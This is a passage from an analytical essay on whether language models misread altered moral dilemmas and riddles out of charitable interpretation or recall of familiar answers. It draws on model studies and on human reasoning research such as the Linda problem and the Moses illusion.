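Defenders can also question the assumption that the writer chose each word with care. Listeners do adjust to careless speakers. Someone who hears "the tall glass" usually expects a shorter glass nearby, because otherwise "the glass" would have been enough. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes experiments in which listeners stopped drawing this inference when they doubted that the speaker had chosen the adjective for a reason. In one experiment, listeners were given no description of the speaker, but the inference was no longer detectable when the speaker used too many or too few adjectives and sometimes called objects by the wrong names.

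These findings help the defence less than they seem to. The listeners had evidence that the speaker was careless, whereas a single cleanly typed dilemma provides no such evidence. A listener can also give up the inference about a shorter glass and still reach for the tall one. Doubting that a speaker had a special reason for saying "tall" is a much smaller step than rejecting the word's literal meaning, which is what a reader has to do with "dead" to answer the familiar trolley problem.

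The most common excuse for an altered dilemma is that the writer misremembered the original. People do misremember riddles, and may forget which track holds the five people or which relatives were in the car with the surgeon's son. This explanation is fairly plausible when the writer has swapped one detail for another of the same kind, but it is weak when the writer has added "dead" to the trolley problem, because the familiar version has no adjective in that position to misremember.

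The defence is stronger when the user may have left something out by accident, though this can't explain words the user added. A hurried user may leave out "not", or forget to mention that the people can't escape. If the prompt doesn't mention escape, a reader should usually assume it's impossible, since people who describe a famous problem tend to rely on what everyone knows about it. If the prompt states that the five people can get off the track, the wording conflicts with the familiar story, and a missing "not" is only one possible explanation.

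The prompt might also be a garbled copy. Faulty scanning or careless editing can change a letter or lose a line, which could explain "van" and many missing words. This explanation is more convincing when the rest of the prompt is also damaged, for the same reason that Gibson's participants corrected more sentences when the surrounding text was full of errors. But a clean prompt with one well-placed adjective doesn't look like a bad copy.

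But a user could also paste somebody else's trick question by mistake. A student who wants the ordinary trolley problem might search for it, find the version with dead people, and copy it without reading closely. This is the one ordinary mistake that could put the word "dead" into an otherwise faultless prompt. The estimate of one accident in 100,000 covers typing errors but not this kind of copying. If such copying were common, the familiar version would deserve a much higher probability than 2%. It probably isn't common, since trick questions usually circulate with some sign that they are tricks.

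## The case that models recall a familiar answer

According to the recall account, when a prompt repeats most of the familiar wording, the usual discussion of one life against five becomes the likely continuation, and changing one word may not be enough to make a different one more likely. On this account, the model does not infer what the writer meant, so its answer is neither charitable nor uncharitable.

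People sometimes do the same. If a colleague asks, "How are you getting home?" you might answer, "Fine, thanks," because her first words trigger a habitual reply before you take in the rest. You haven't concluded that she meant to ask about your health.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who call this failure "phantom recall", tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, where they "confidently reproduce memorized solutions" that no longer fitted. When a model gave an unexpected but logically valid answer, the researchers reworded the puzzle to remove the second interpretation. This answers the objection that the puzzles were ambiguous, but it doesn't rule out charitable reading, because a reader can suspect that even a clear sentence contains a mistake.

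Some similar evidence comes from moral material. *MORABLES* (2025), which tests whether models can match fables to their morals, reports that altered versions showed that even large models relied on memorization.

### A stored answer or a stored method

The strict version of the account, in which a model retrieves a finished answer, is too simple for some cases. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* includes a puzzle about whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same color, if two of different colors both turn the third color when they meet. They can't, and the usual proof relies on a quantity that no meeting can change. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, and the answer is easily yes because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

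OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the altered version, but it did so by putting the new number into the proof for the original. It found that the proof no longer ruled out a single color and concluded that a single color was possible. So it didn't treat the 15 as a slip or repeat the original answer, but it does seem to have recalled the original method.

A looser version of the account fits this better, in which familiar wording prompts the model to use a familiar method, which often leads to the familiar answer. Of o1's 97 answers to the altered puzzles, 22 were wrong and followed the original solution almost exactly. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) suggests that the general form of a riddle can have a similar effect, even when the text isn't based on a particular riddle.

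### Why familiar wording would have this effect

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for this. They argue that to understand a language model, we should ask what problem it was trained to solve, much as biologists explain human back pain by noting that our spines evolved for walking on four legs. Language models were trained to predict the next word of internet text, and McCoy and colleagues expected this to affect how the models perform other tasks. In particular, they expected a model to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text.

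"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks where the probability of the task or text should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifting by 13 appears over 100 times more often in internet text than shifting by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence that began "Well, it was not exactly planned" when it was shifted by 13. When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

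The probability of the correct answer also affected accuracy. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was an unlikely one. It also counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29, a number people write less often.

Charity can't explain the counting error, because 30 isn't the right answer to any version of the question the user might have meant. A model can evidently give a wrong answer because that answer is frequent, without interpreting what the user meant.

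An altered dilemma meets both conditions because it is a rare task that looks like a very common one, and its correct answer is much less common than the standard discussion. But a rare task doesn't always lead to the familiar answer. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues changed 9/5 to 7/5 and 32 to 31, it answered 457.6, which is neither the correct result, 490.2, nor the Fahrenheit one, 622.4.

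McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis. They assumed that prediction matters more because it takes up far more of the training. But later stages of training can reduce the effects of prediction. GPT-4o solved about 20% of the 97 altered puzzles, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, solved 74%.

The mechanism also partly resembles noisy-channel inference, since a defender could say that a model acquires its prior by training on prediction. But a charitable reader also weighs how likely the writer was to make such a slip. A model that gives the familiar answer regardless of that likelihood is using only the prior.

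### Thirty reworded scenarios

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios matched people's almost perfectly, and suggested that models might replace some human participants. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the ratings matched only because the scenarios resembled text the model had already seen, and ran an experiment to test this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*.

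The researchers took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. Then 374 people in the United States rated either the originals or the reworded versions on a scale from -4, extremely unethical, to +4, extremely ethical. Four models rated both sets, ten times each. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

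The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. The last column shows how much the average rating of a scenario changed after the rewording.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Correlation between the rater's own two sets | Average movement, in points |
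|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All four models agreed closely with people about the originals but much less about the reworded versions. People changed their ratings when the meaning changed, but GPT-4o-mini mostly didn't, as these examples show.

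| Change to the scenario | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" / "to shave him" | -2.94 / 0.48 | -3.90 / -3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor / an elderly mosquito | -2.36 / 1.22 | -3.47 / -3.28 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon / running on the course, in order to win | -2.51 / 1.22 | -3.80 / -3.90 |
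| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner / its key | 3.36 / -0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / -1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | -2.78 / 1.24 | -3.96 / -1.59 |

In eight of the 30 scenarios, people's average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale, from ethical to unethical or the reverse, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. It even rated running a marathon on the proper course slightly worse than cheating.

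Llama and Centaur did better. Their two sets of ratings were more alike than people's, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In a separate test, the rewording still affected their ratings differently from people's.

### Whether charity could explain the ratings

The defence ought to be strong in a case like the beard scenario. "Shame" and "shave" differ by one letter, and "cut the beard off to shave him" is odd wording, because cutting off a beard is already most of a shave. A reader who saw the sentence in an email could reasonably suspect a typo.

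But the researchers had told both people and models that some items might contain surprising words, and added, "These are not errors." A reader who believes this has no reason to treat "shave" as a mistake. GPT-4o-mini rated the scenario almost as if it still said "shame", so it either failed to use the instruction or missed the changed word, and neither is a sensible inference about the writer. The experiment had no comparison without the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction made any difference.

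People didn't all read the new versions literally either. For the beard scenario, the standard deviation of their ratings, which measures how widely they differed, rose from 1.80 to 2.26. Some of that increase may reflect moral disagreement, for instance over whether the elder had agreed to be shaved. Such disagreement is a weaker explanation for the marathon ratings, which had a standard deviation of 2.68, because hardly anyone objects to running a marathon on its course. Some people probably still had a shortcut in mind. Similarly, helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" got a positive average rating, 1.76, perhaps because some participants read it as helping him across.

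Some people seem to have answered the original scenario too, even after being told the wording was correct. They may have skimmed, or decided the researchers had made a mistake anyway. The difference from the models is that enough people noticed the change to move the average by several points.

The answer about the elderly mosquito is harder to excuse as a charitable reading. Nobody types "mosquito" when they mean "neighbor", and even a reader who finds the sentence absurd has just read that absurd items are intentional. The same goes for the briefcase answer, because "key" makes an ordinary sentence with a different and slightly suspicious meaning.

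The published ratings allow a further test, based on the two terms of the noisy-channel formula. If GPT-4o-mini had been correcting slips, its ratings should have stayed the same for small changes that look like typos and shifted for large ones that don't. They shifted by 0.08 points for "shave", 0.19 for "mosquito" and 0.10 for the marathon. The largest shift, 2.37 points, came when "stray cats" became "rats", one of the smaller changes. Thirty scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, but GPT-4o-mini doesn't appear to have weighed how likely each slip was.

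The rats are also hard to explain by strict recall, because a stored rating for killing cats wouldn't have changed. The scenarios are also less famous than the trolley problem. Most came from psychology studies that few people have read, so models probably didn't have a stored answer for each one. Schröder and colleagues claim only that models respond similarly to texts with similar words, even when the meanings differ. A model could instead have judged the scenario by a few loaded phrases, such as "lashed his pony", which would be shallow reading but wouldn't require remembering anything in particular.

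All four models are also old. The newest dates from 2025 and is built on a Llama model from 2024. None reasoned at length before giving a rating, and their prompts included sample scenarios with ratings, which may have encouraged quick answers in the same style. The experiment is good evidence that a model can ignore a change without interpreting it, but someone would have to rerun it on current models to find out how often they do so.

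### Trolley problems with different facts

If trolley wording always triggered the same answer, models would pull the lever no matter what was on the tracks. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 scenarios from a popular online game of absurd trolley problems. The models had to answer yes or no and explain why, and were sometimes told to follow a particular ethical view.

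The models' answers changed with the facts. Every model pulled the lever in the ordinary version, and every model refused in a scenario about a bribe. Most pulled it to save five people at the cost of their life savings, but left it alone when their best friend was involved. This counts against the strictest version of the recall account, in which a trolley and a lever are enough to determine the answer.

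It counts for less against the looser version. The change in each of these scenarios, such as a bribe or a best friend, is the whole point of the scenario and takes up much of the text, so the wording is less like the original's than if only one adjective had changed. The game is also well known, with over 100 million votes from players, and models may have learned from discussions of its variants.

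The published list of scenarios also doesn't fully match the discussion of the results. The list includes a trolley heading for five sentient lobsters, but the discussion describes a choice between a cat and five lobsters, so it's not always clear which facts the models were responding to. Ding and colleagues mainly studied how ethical instructions affect the answers. Their results show only that models can respond to large changes, not whether they would notice that five people were already dead.

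### The facsimile problem

Recall also makes it hard to test whether a model understands ethics. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, is one of the paper's authors. According to the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), he and his coauthors distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might, and he wants tests that could show it.

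Such tests would use questions that models haven't seen before, since their training data may include every standard dilemma along with the commentary on it. They would ask the same question in different words and formats to check whether the answer stays the same, and they would vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model's answer should change when the party is mentioned, but not when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday.

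When a model copies a familiar answer to an ordinary dilemma, the copying is hard to spot because the answer is usually a good one. Altering the dilemma so that the familiar answer is wrong makes the copying visible. People who study moral competence are interested in substitution for this reason, even though few users will ever need advice about a trolley heading toward five people who are already dead.

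Haas and colleagues want tests that include both small changes that should matter and equally small changes that shouldn't. The changes in Schröder and colleagues' scenarios are mostly of the first kind, with no set of the second kind for comparison. Without that set, one can't tell whether a model never responds to small changes or has trouble with moral ones in particular.

Charitable reading also complicates these tests, because a morally competent person who took "dead" for a mistake would give the standard answer too. An unchanged answer alone therefore doesn't prove incompetence. Anyone who uses altered dilemmas to test competence needs to tell the model that the wording is deliberate, as Schröder and colleagues did.

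### What recall would show about moral reasoning

Some people infer from substitution that models are morally shallow, meaning they produce moral language without any grasp of what makes an act right or wrong. If the recall account is correct, part of this follows. When a model recommends pulling the lever because one death is better than five, but the five are already dead, it did not base its answer on the reason it gave. Its correct answer to the familiar version is then also weaker evidence of understanding, because it would have given the same answer if the facts had been different.

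But the model may still reason well about the cases it does take in. Suppose a judge picks up the wrong file and writes a careful ruling on somebody else's case. The mistake is serious, and the ruling is useless to the people in court. We learn from it that the judge didn't check the file, but very little about how well she understands the law.

We could test whether the model misreads the dilemma or reasons badly about it by having it list the facts before it answers. If it writes that the five people are dead and then leaves the lever alone, it had misread the dilemma earlier. If it writes this and still pulls the lever to save them, its reasoning is at fault.

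One objection is that noticing what matters is part of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, count it as the first of four abilities. The others are turning the facts into moral considerations, weighing them, and recommending something that fits the result. On this view, a model that overlooks the word "dead" has failed morally at the first step. That is fair, but overlooking a fact because the wording was familiar is different from not knowing that the fact would matter. Only the second would suggest that the model has no grasp of ethics.

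Zhu and Lazar have some evidence about the second. They used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Leading models covered about 70% of the points when they simply discussed 100 of these cases, but between 84% and 89% when asked to write such lists themselves. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers.

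This is encouraging, but the recall account could plausibly explain it too. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the points in its lists, nearly as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If such a weak model does so well, training on prediction may be enough to teach models to list the considerations that usually come up. The result is therefore better evidence that models can identify what usually matters than that they can tell what matters in a case that differs from the usual one.

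The evidence on weighing is worse for the models, and it doesn't depend on famous dilemmas. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of wrongful acts and asked which was worse. If a model ranks acts by how wrong they are, and it finds disloyalty worse than desecration and desecration worse than causing distress, it should also find disloyalty worse than causing distress. By a lenient standard, the models' choices fitted some ranking in 36 of 60 sets.

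Wasson and colleagues also showed each pair in reverse order, which changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, gave matching results in only three of six. But when the researchers averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible ranking, close to the one most people give. Someone who saw only the averages would have thought the models had stable values, which their individual choices didn't show.

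These results are better evidence of shallowness than substitution is, because the models had no well-known answer to recall and still didn't weigh the acts consistently. But Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and took each choice from the first token of the reply, and models that can reason first sometimes reach different conclusions. People's moral choices also shift with the order of the options, so some inconsistency is compatible with having moral views.

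## How the same defence was tested on human reasoners

Psychologists had a version of this argument about people long before it arose about language models. They found simple questions that most people answered wrongly, and critics replied, often citing Grice, that participants had interpreted the questions in a sensible way that the experimenters hadn't intended. Faulty reasoning and a different interpretation could both explain the wrong answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers usually removed the feature of the question that invited the unintended interpretation and checked whether the error went away.

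### The Linda problem

The most famous of these disputes began with Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer.

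If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This is an instance of the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and psychologists call breaking it the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people commit it because they judge how well each description fits Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better.

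The Gricean objection is that people who offer a choice between two things usually mean them as alternatives. If a waiter offers you soup, or soup and bread, you take the first option to be soup without bread. Similarly, a participant who assumes the experimenter is cooperative may hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". The popular answer is then sensible, because Linda probably is a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman considered this objection themselves, suggesting that participants might find the question too trivial to take literally. People who defend models make the same point about the dead-people trolley problem.

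### Ruling out "and not a feminist"

Researchers tried to block this interpretation by rewording the options or adding a new one. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviews many of these attempts, including experiments by Messer and Griggs, Morier and Borgida, Macdonald and Gilhooly, and Politzer and Noveck. The table also includes Tversky and Kahneman's own attempt.

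| Change to the task | Who tried it | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | Tversky and Kahneman | 82% | 57% |
| A similar phrase, beginning "regardless of" | Messer and Griggs | 77% | 56% |
| A further option, "bank teller who is not a feminist" | Morier and Borgida | 80% | 77% |
| A further option of the same kind, in a problem about a man called Bill | Morier and Borgida | 77% | 49% |
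| "May or may not be active", in a question about Linda ten years from now | Macdonald and Gilhooly | 75% | 21% |
| A different problem, comparing taking an exam with failing or passing it | Politzer and Noveck | 77% | 29% |

The error rate fell every time, by between 3 and 54 percentage points. The two largest drops are the hardest to interpret, because one also involved a new question about the future and the other a different story. Adding the further option to the list is a cleaner test, because readers who see "bank teller who is not a feminist" have little reason to take plain "bank teller" to mean the same thing. In the Linda problem, adding it barely reduced the error rate.

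Rewording can also introduce a new hint. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to "Linda is a bank teller" doesn't change the possibilities the statement describes, but Tversky and Kahneman suspected that some participants took the phrase as a sign that Linda had feminist leanings. When separate groups rated each statement on a nine-point scale, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9, and "bank teller and active feminist" 4.5.

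Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested this more directly by asking people what they had understood. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 32 of their 61 participants (52%) broke the conjunction rule, but only 16 (26%) both broke it and said they had taken "bank teller" to leave Linda's feminism open. By this count, misinterpretation explains half of the errors, which is probably an overestimate. People gave their interpretations after answering, so some may have chosen one that justified their answer. The count also attributes an error to misinterpretation if the person took "bank teller" to mean that Linda was probably a feminist too, which is a poor reason for ranking "bank teller" lower.

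Tversky and Kahneman had asked physicians a similar question, with a very different result. The physicians ranked, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. The instructions said the patient could have more than one. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked afterwards how they had read the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. When the researchers showed another group of physicians their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they didn't defend their answers. If they had merely understood the question differently, we would expect them to say so.

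Later experiments combined several precautions. In *The conjunction fallacy* (2004), Tentori, Bonini and Osherson included the "and not" option from the start. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson had people bet on future events and reminded them that both events had to happen for the combined bet to pay. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020) reviews this work and concludes that the original error rates were "somewhat inflated", but that most participants still made the error with these precautions in place.

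### Asking how many

Critics also blamed the word "probability". In everyday speech it can mean something like plausibility, and Linda is arguably more plausible as a feminist bank teller than as a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave a Gricean reason for choosing that meaning. Participants can apply the conjunction rule without reading the description of Linda, so the description is irrelevant if the experimenter meant mathematical probability. A cooperative participant therefore looks for a meaning of "probability" that makes the description relevant.

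They first checked whether people do this. Eighteen students in Munich answered the Linda problem, then explained "probability" as they would to someone still learning German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, or both, then explained "frequency" in the same way. Of their 55 paraphrases, 54 were mathematical.

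The error rates differed just as sharply. Of the students who ranked probabilities, 83% broke the rule. None of the 20 who estimated frequencies did, and in a second test only 3 of 23 (13%) did. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also tested a version that described 200 women, picked Linda from them at random, and asked for probabilities. The error rate was 67%, which suggests that the word "probability" mattered more than the mention of 200 women.

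In another experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the word "probability" but first asked participants to rate how typical Linda was of each group. Participants had then already used the description, so they no longer needed to interpret "probability" in a way that made it relevant. Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among participants who thought aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made such a difference. The drop in errors is still good evidence for the defence, because the critical question stayed the same and only its conversational setting changed.

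The frequency results have a rival explanation. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. In a problem about a health survey, they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the participants, 65% gave the second a higher estimate. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. A percentage is already mathematical, so the ambiguity of "probability" can't have caused the errors in the percentage version. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also accept that asking for estimates instead of ranks accounts for about 30 of the roughly 70 percentage points between the usual probability and frequency versions.

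### A test that both sides designed

Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter (*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in a sentence about party guests. The phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" is clumsy but rules out that reading. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

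Separate groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, participants also judged.

| Unrelated categories | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

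Hertwig's phrase removed the error when there were no unrelated categories, but made no difference when there were one or five. Neither Hertwig nor Kahneman had expected this. Kahneman suggested that an unrelated category encourages people to compare stereotypes, while a single question gets them to attend to its wording. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had mostly lowered the estimates for bank tellers and had hardly changed those for the combined group. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people could avoid the error under some conditions.

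So some of the apparent errors in the Linda problem were not errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that between 20% and 50% of people read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", and others probably took "probability" to mean plausibility. But when researchers blocked these interpretations and still asked which statement was more probable, often half or more of the participants got it wrong. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, credit the Gricean critics with improving the experiments but deny that any of their controls eliminated the effect. That seems right about the ranking and betting versions, though the frequency versions come close to an exception.

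### The counters and the teddy bear

Tversky and Kahneman compared their participants to children in Jean Piaget's experiments on conservation, the understanding that rearranging things doesn't change how much there is. The comparison suited their critics better than Tversky and Kahneman probably realised, because researchers had already reanalysed one of those experiments in Gricean terms.

In Piaget's number task, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Many children under about six say the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that they didn't yet understand number. But an adult who deliberately changes something and repeats a question gives the child reason to think the answer has changed.

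McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974), in *Conservation Accidents*, removed that reason. They tested 80 children between about four and six. In one condition, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped from its box and messed up the row, so the change looked like an accident and the adult had a good reason to ask again. Most of the children said that the numbers were still the same, but only a minority did when the adult moved the counters on purpose into much the same arrangement.

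This result supports the defence more clearly than most of the Linda experiments do, because the teddy bear doesn't make the counting any easier. But the bear may distract the children. A child who was watching it instead of the counters might also say "the same", because she hadn't noticed the change. Moore and Frye raised this problem in 1986. An experimenter can check for it by having the bear take a counter away, since a child who is following what happens should then say that the numbers differ.

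The experiment also illustrates the relevance objection. The children assumed that a deliberate change mattered and an accidental one didn't. A model that read an altered dilemma the same way would take the word "dead" seriously unless it had reason to think the word was an accident.

### The Moses illusion

Another well-known error resembles substitution more closely. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah took the animals. As with an altered dilemma, one detail differed from the familiar story, and people gave the familiar answer anyway.

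This could be charity. The question makes sense with "Noah" in it, and Moses is an easy name to say by mistake, so in conversation most of us would answer "two" and let the slip pass. The name matters too, since people readily noticed the error when the question was about Nixon, whom nobody would confuse with Noah.

The other explanation, shallow processing, is that people check only roughly whether each word fits the story, and that Moses, another bearded man from the Old Testament, fits well enough. This also explains why Nixon doesn't fool them. We therefore can't use the similarity of the names to decide between the two explanations, just as we couldn't when Cai and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Snoopy the cat.

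Instructions are a better test, because someone who spots a slip and politely ignores it should be able to point it out when asked. Reder and Kusbit (1991), in *Locus of the Moses Illusion*, told some participants to watch for questions with a wrong detail, and told others to ignore such details and answer what the question was meant to ask. The first group still missed many errors. They also found their task harder than the second group did, although the second group had to do what everyone does according to the charitable explanation. These results favor shallow processing over charitable reading.

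This doesn't quite rule out repair. People correct many slips without noticing, so a participant might replace "Moses" with "Noah" too early to report it. But a reader weighing the probabilities should make fewer repairs after a warning that some questions contain deliberate errors. If people still answer "two" after that warning, they are weighing the probabilities badly or not at all. Unconscious repair that ignores evidence about the speaker is hard to tell apart from careless reading.

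### When a disappearing error supports the defence

*How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) argues that the right distinctions can make apparently stable errors "disappear, reappear, or even invert". Making an error disappear doesn't by itself show why it occurred. When removing the unrelated categories made one version of the Linda error disappear, the two people who had designed the experiment still disagreed about the reason.

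The defence gains support when removing the misleading cue eliminates the error without changing much else about the task. Asking how many women are bank tellers removes an ambiguous word, but may also make the reasoning easier. Asking about typicality first is a better test because it leaves the critical question unchanged. Researchers also need a version in which the change should alter the answer, such as the one where the bear takes a counter away, to check that people are still paying attention. If some of the error persists after several different attempts to remove the cue, as it did with the conjunction fallacy, the defence can explain at most the part of the error that disappeared.

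### Applying the test to models

The cue is harder to remove from an altered dilemma. A charitable reader thinks the writer meant the ordinary trolley problem because the prompt closely resembles it. One could rewrite the prompt with a runaway cart in a mine and no lever, and a model that had answered the familiar version might now get it right. But the rewriting would also remove the wording that, on the recall account, triggers the familiar answer, so both accounts predict the improvement. Telling the model that the prompt contains no typos avoids this problem because the dilemma's wording stays the same.

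The Linda debate also concerns an implicature rather than the correction of a mistake, so even if the Gricean critics were entirely right, that would support the charitable-reading defence only indirectly. The Moses illusion is the better comparison, and the evidence there favours careless reading as the explanation.

We know from everyday life that adults and children work out what others mean, so it is reasonable to suspect that they also do this in an experiment. Anyone who makes the same defence of a language model has to show, among other things, that the model has this ability.

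Hertwig and Gigerenzer could recruit students who had never seen the Linda problem, but a current language model's training data almost certainly includes both the problem and the right answer.

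## Whether failures follow the fame of the original

Every capable language model has probably seen the trolley problem, but researchers can still compare famous problems with obscure ones. Both the recall account and the charitable-reading defence predict that models will answer the familiar version more often when the original is famous. On the recall account, this happens because a model has more to recall when a text appears thousands of times in its training data. The charitable-reading defence points out that more people ask about famous dilemmas, so someone who sends a near-copy of one is more likely to want the original, which the noisy-channel formula represents as a higher prior.

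A fame effect therefore settles little until we know what makes it larger or smaller. On a charitable reading, it should depend on how easily the change could be a slip. Keep the invented chances of a slip from the earlier calculations, and suppose that 95% of people who send a near-copy of the trolley problem want the original, but only 50% of people who send a near-copy of some little-known dilemma do. A charitable reader would then give the original these probabilities:

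| Change | Famous dilemma | Little-known dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| One letter, as in "van" for "man" | 66% | 9% |
| An added word, as in "dead" | 2% | 0.1% |

The original's fame makes a difference of 57 percentage points when the change looks like a typo, but less than two when the change is an added word. The recall account gives no reason to expect this contrast, because both changes leave nearly all of the familiar wording in place.

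A note saying that the wording contains no mistakes should also remove most of the gap between famous and obscure dilemmas if charity caused that gap, but not if recall did.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tried something similar with puzzles. Their annotators collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese, most of them classics, and changed a key condition in each. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive toward each other, and the solver must say when they will meet. Changing one Chinese character makes the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. Across more than 20 models, average scores were 52 points lower on the altered problems. When the researchers guaranteed in an added note that the problems were correct and asked models to read them strictly literally, scores on the altered problems rose by only about five points.

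Even if charity explains that whole improvement, it accounts for only about a tenth of the drop. Results varied by model, with OpenAI's o1 going from 30 to 41 and Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S getting slightly worse. All of the models date from early 2025 or before. Yan and colleagues had no matching set of obscure problems, so they could not check whether the note helped more with famous ones.

### Thirty riddles without their tricks

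The most detailed evidence on fame comes from *The Riddle Riddle*, in which researchers at Princeton took 30 riddles from the internet and reworded each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no clever explanation.

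Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. One hundred adults answered six questions each on paper, three genuine and three altered, with no time limit. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did the opposite, with 50.5% and 80.5%. (These figures use the more permissive of two answer keys.)

Models used a trick on about 50% of all altered riddles, compared with 12% for people. Of the models' errors on these riddles, 90.8% involved an unnecessary trick, but this figure is less informative because looking for a trick is almost the only way to get such easy questions wrong.

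A model might treat an altered riddle as a riddle but invent a new twist instead of giving the original's answer. That would be an unnecessary trick, but not substitution. The researchers recorded whether the reasoning was inventive or literal, so their results cover more than substitution.

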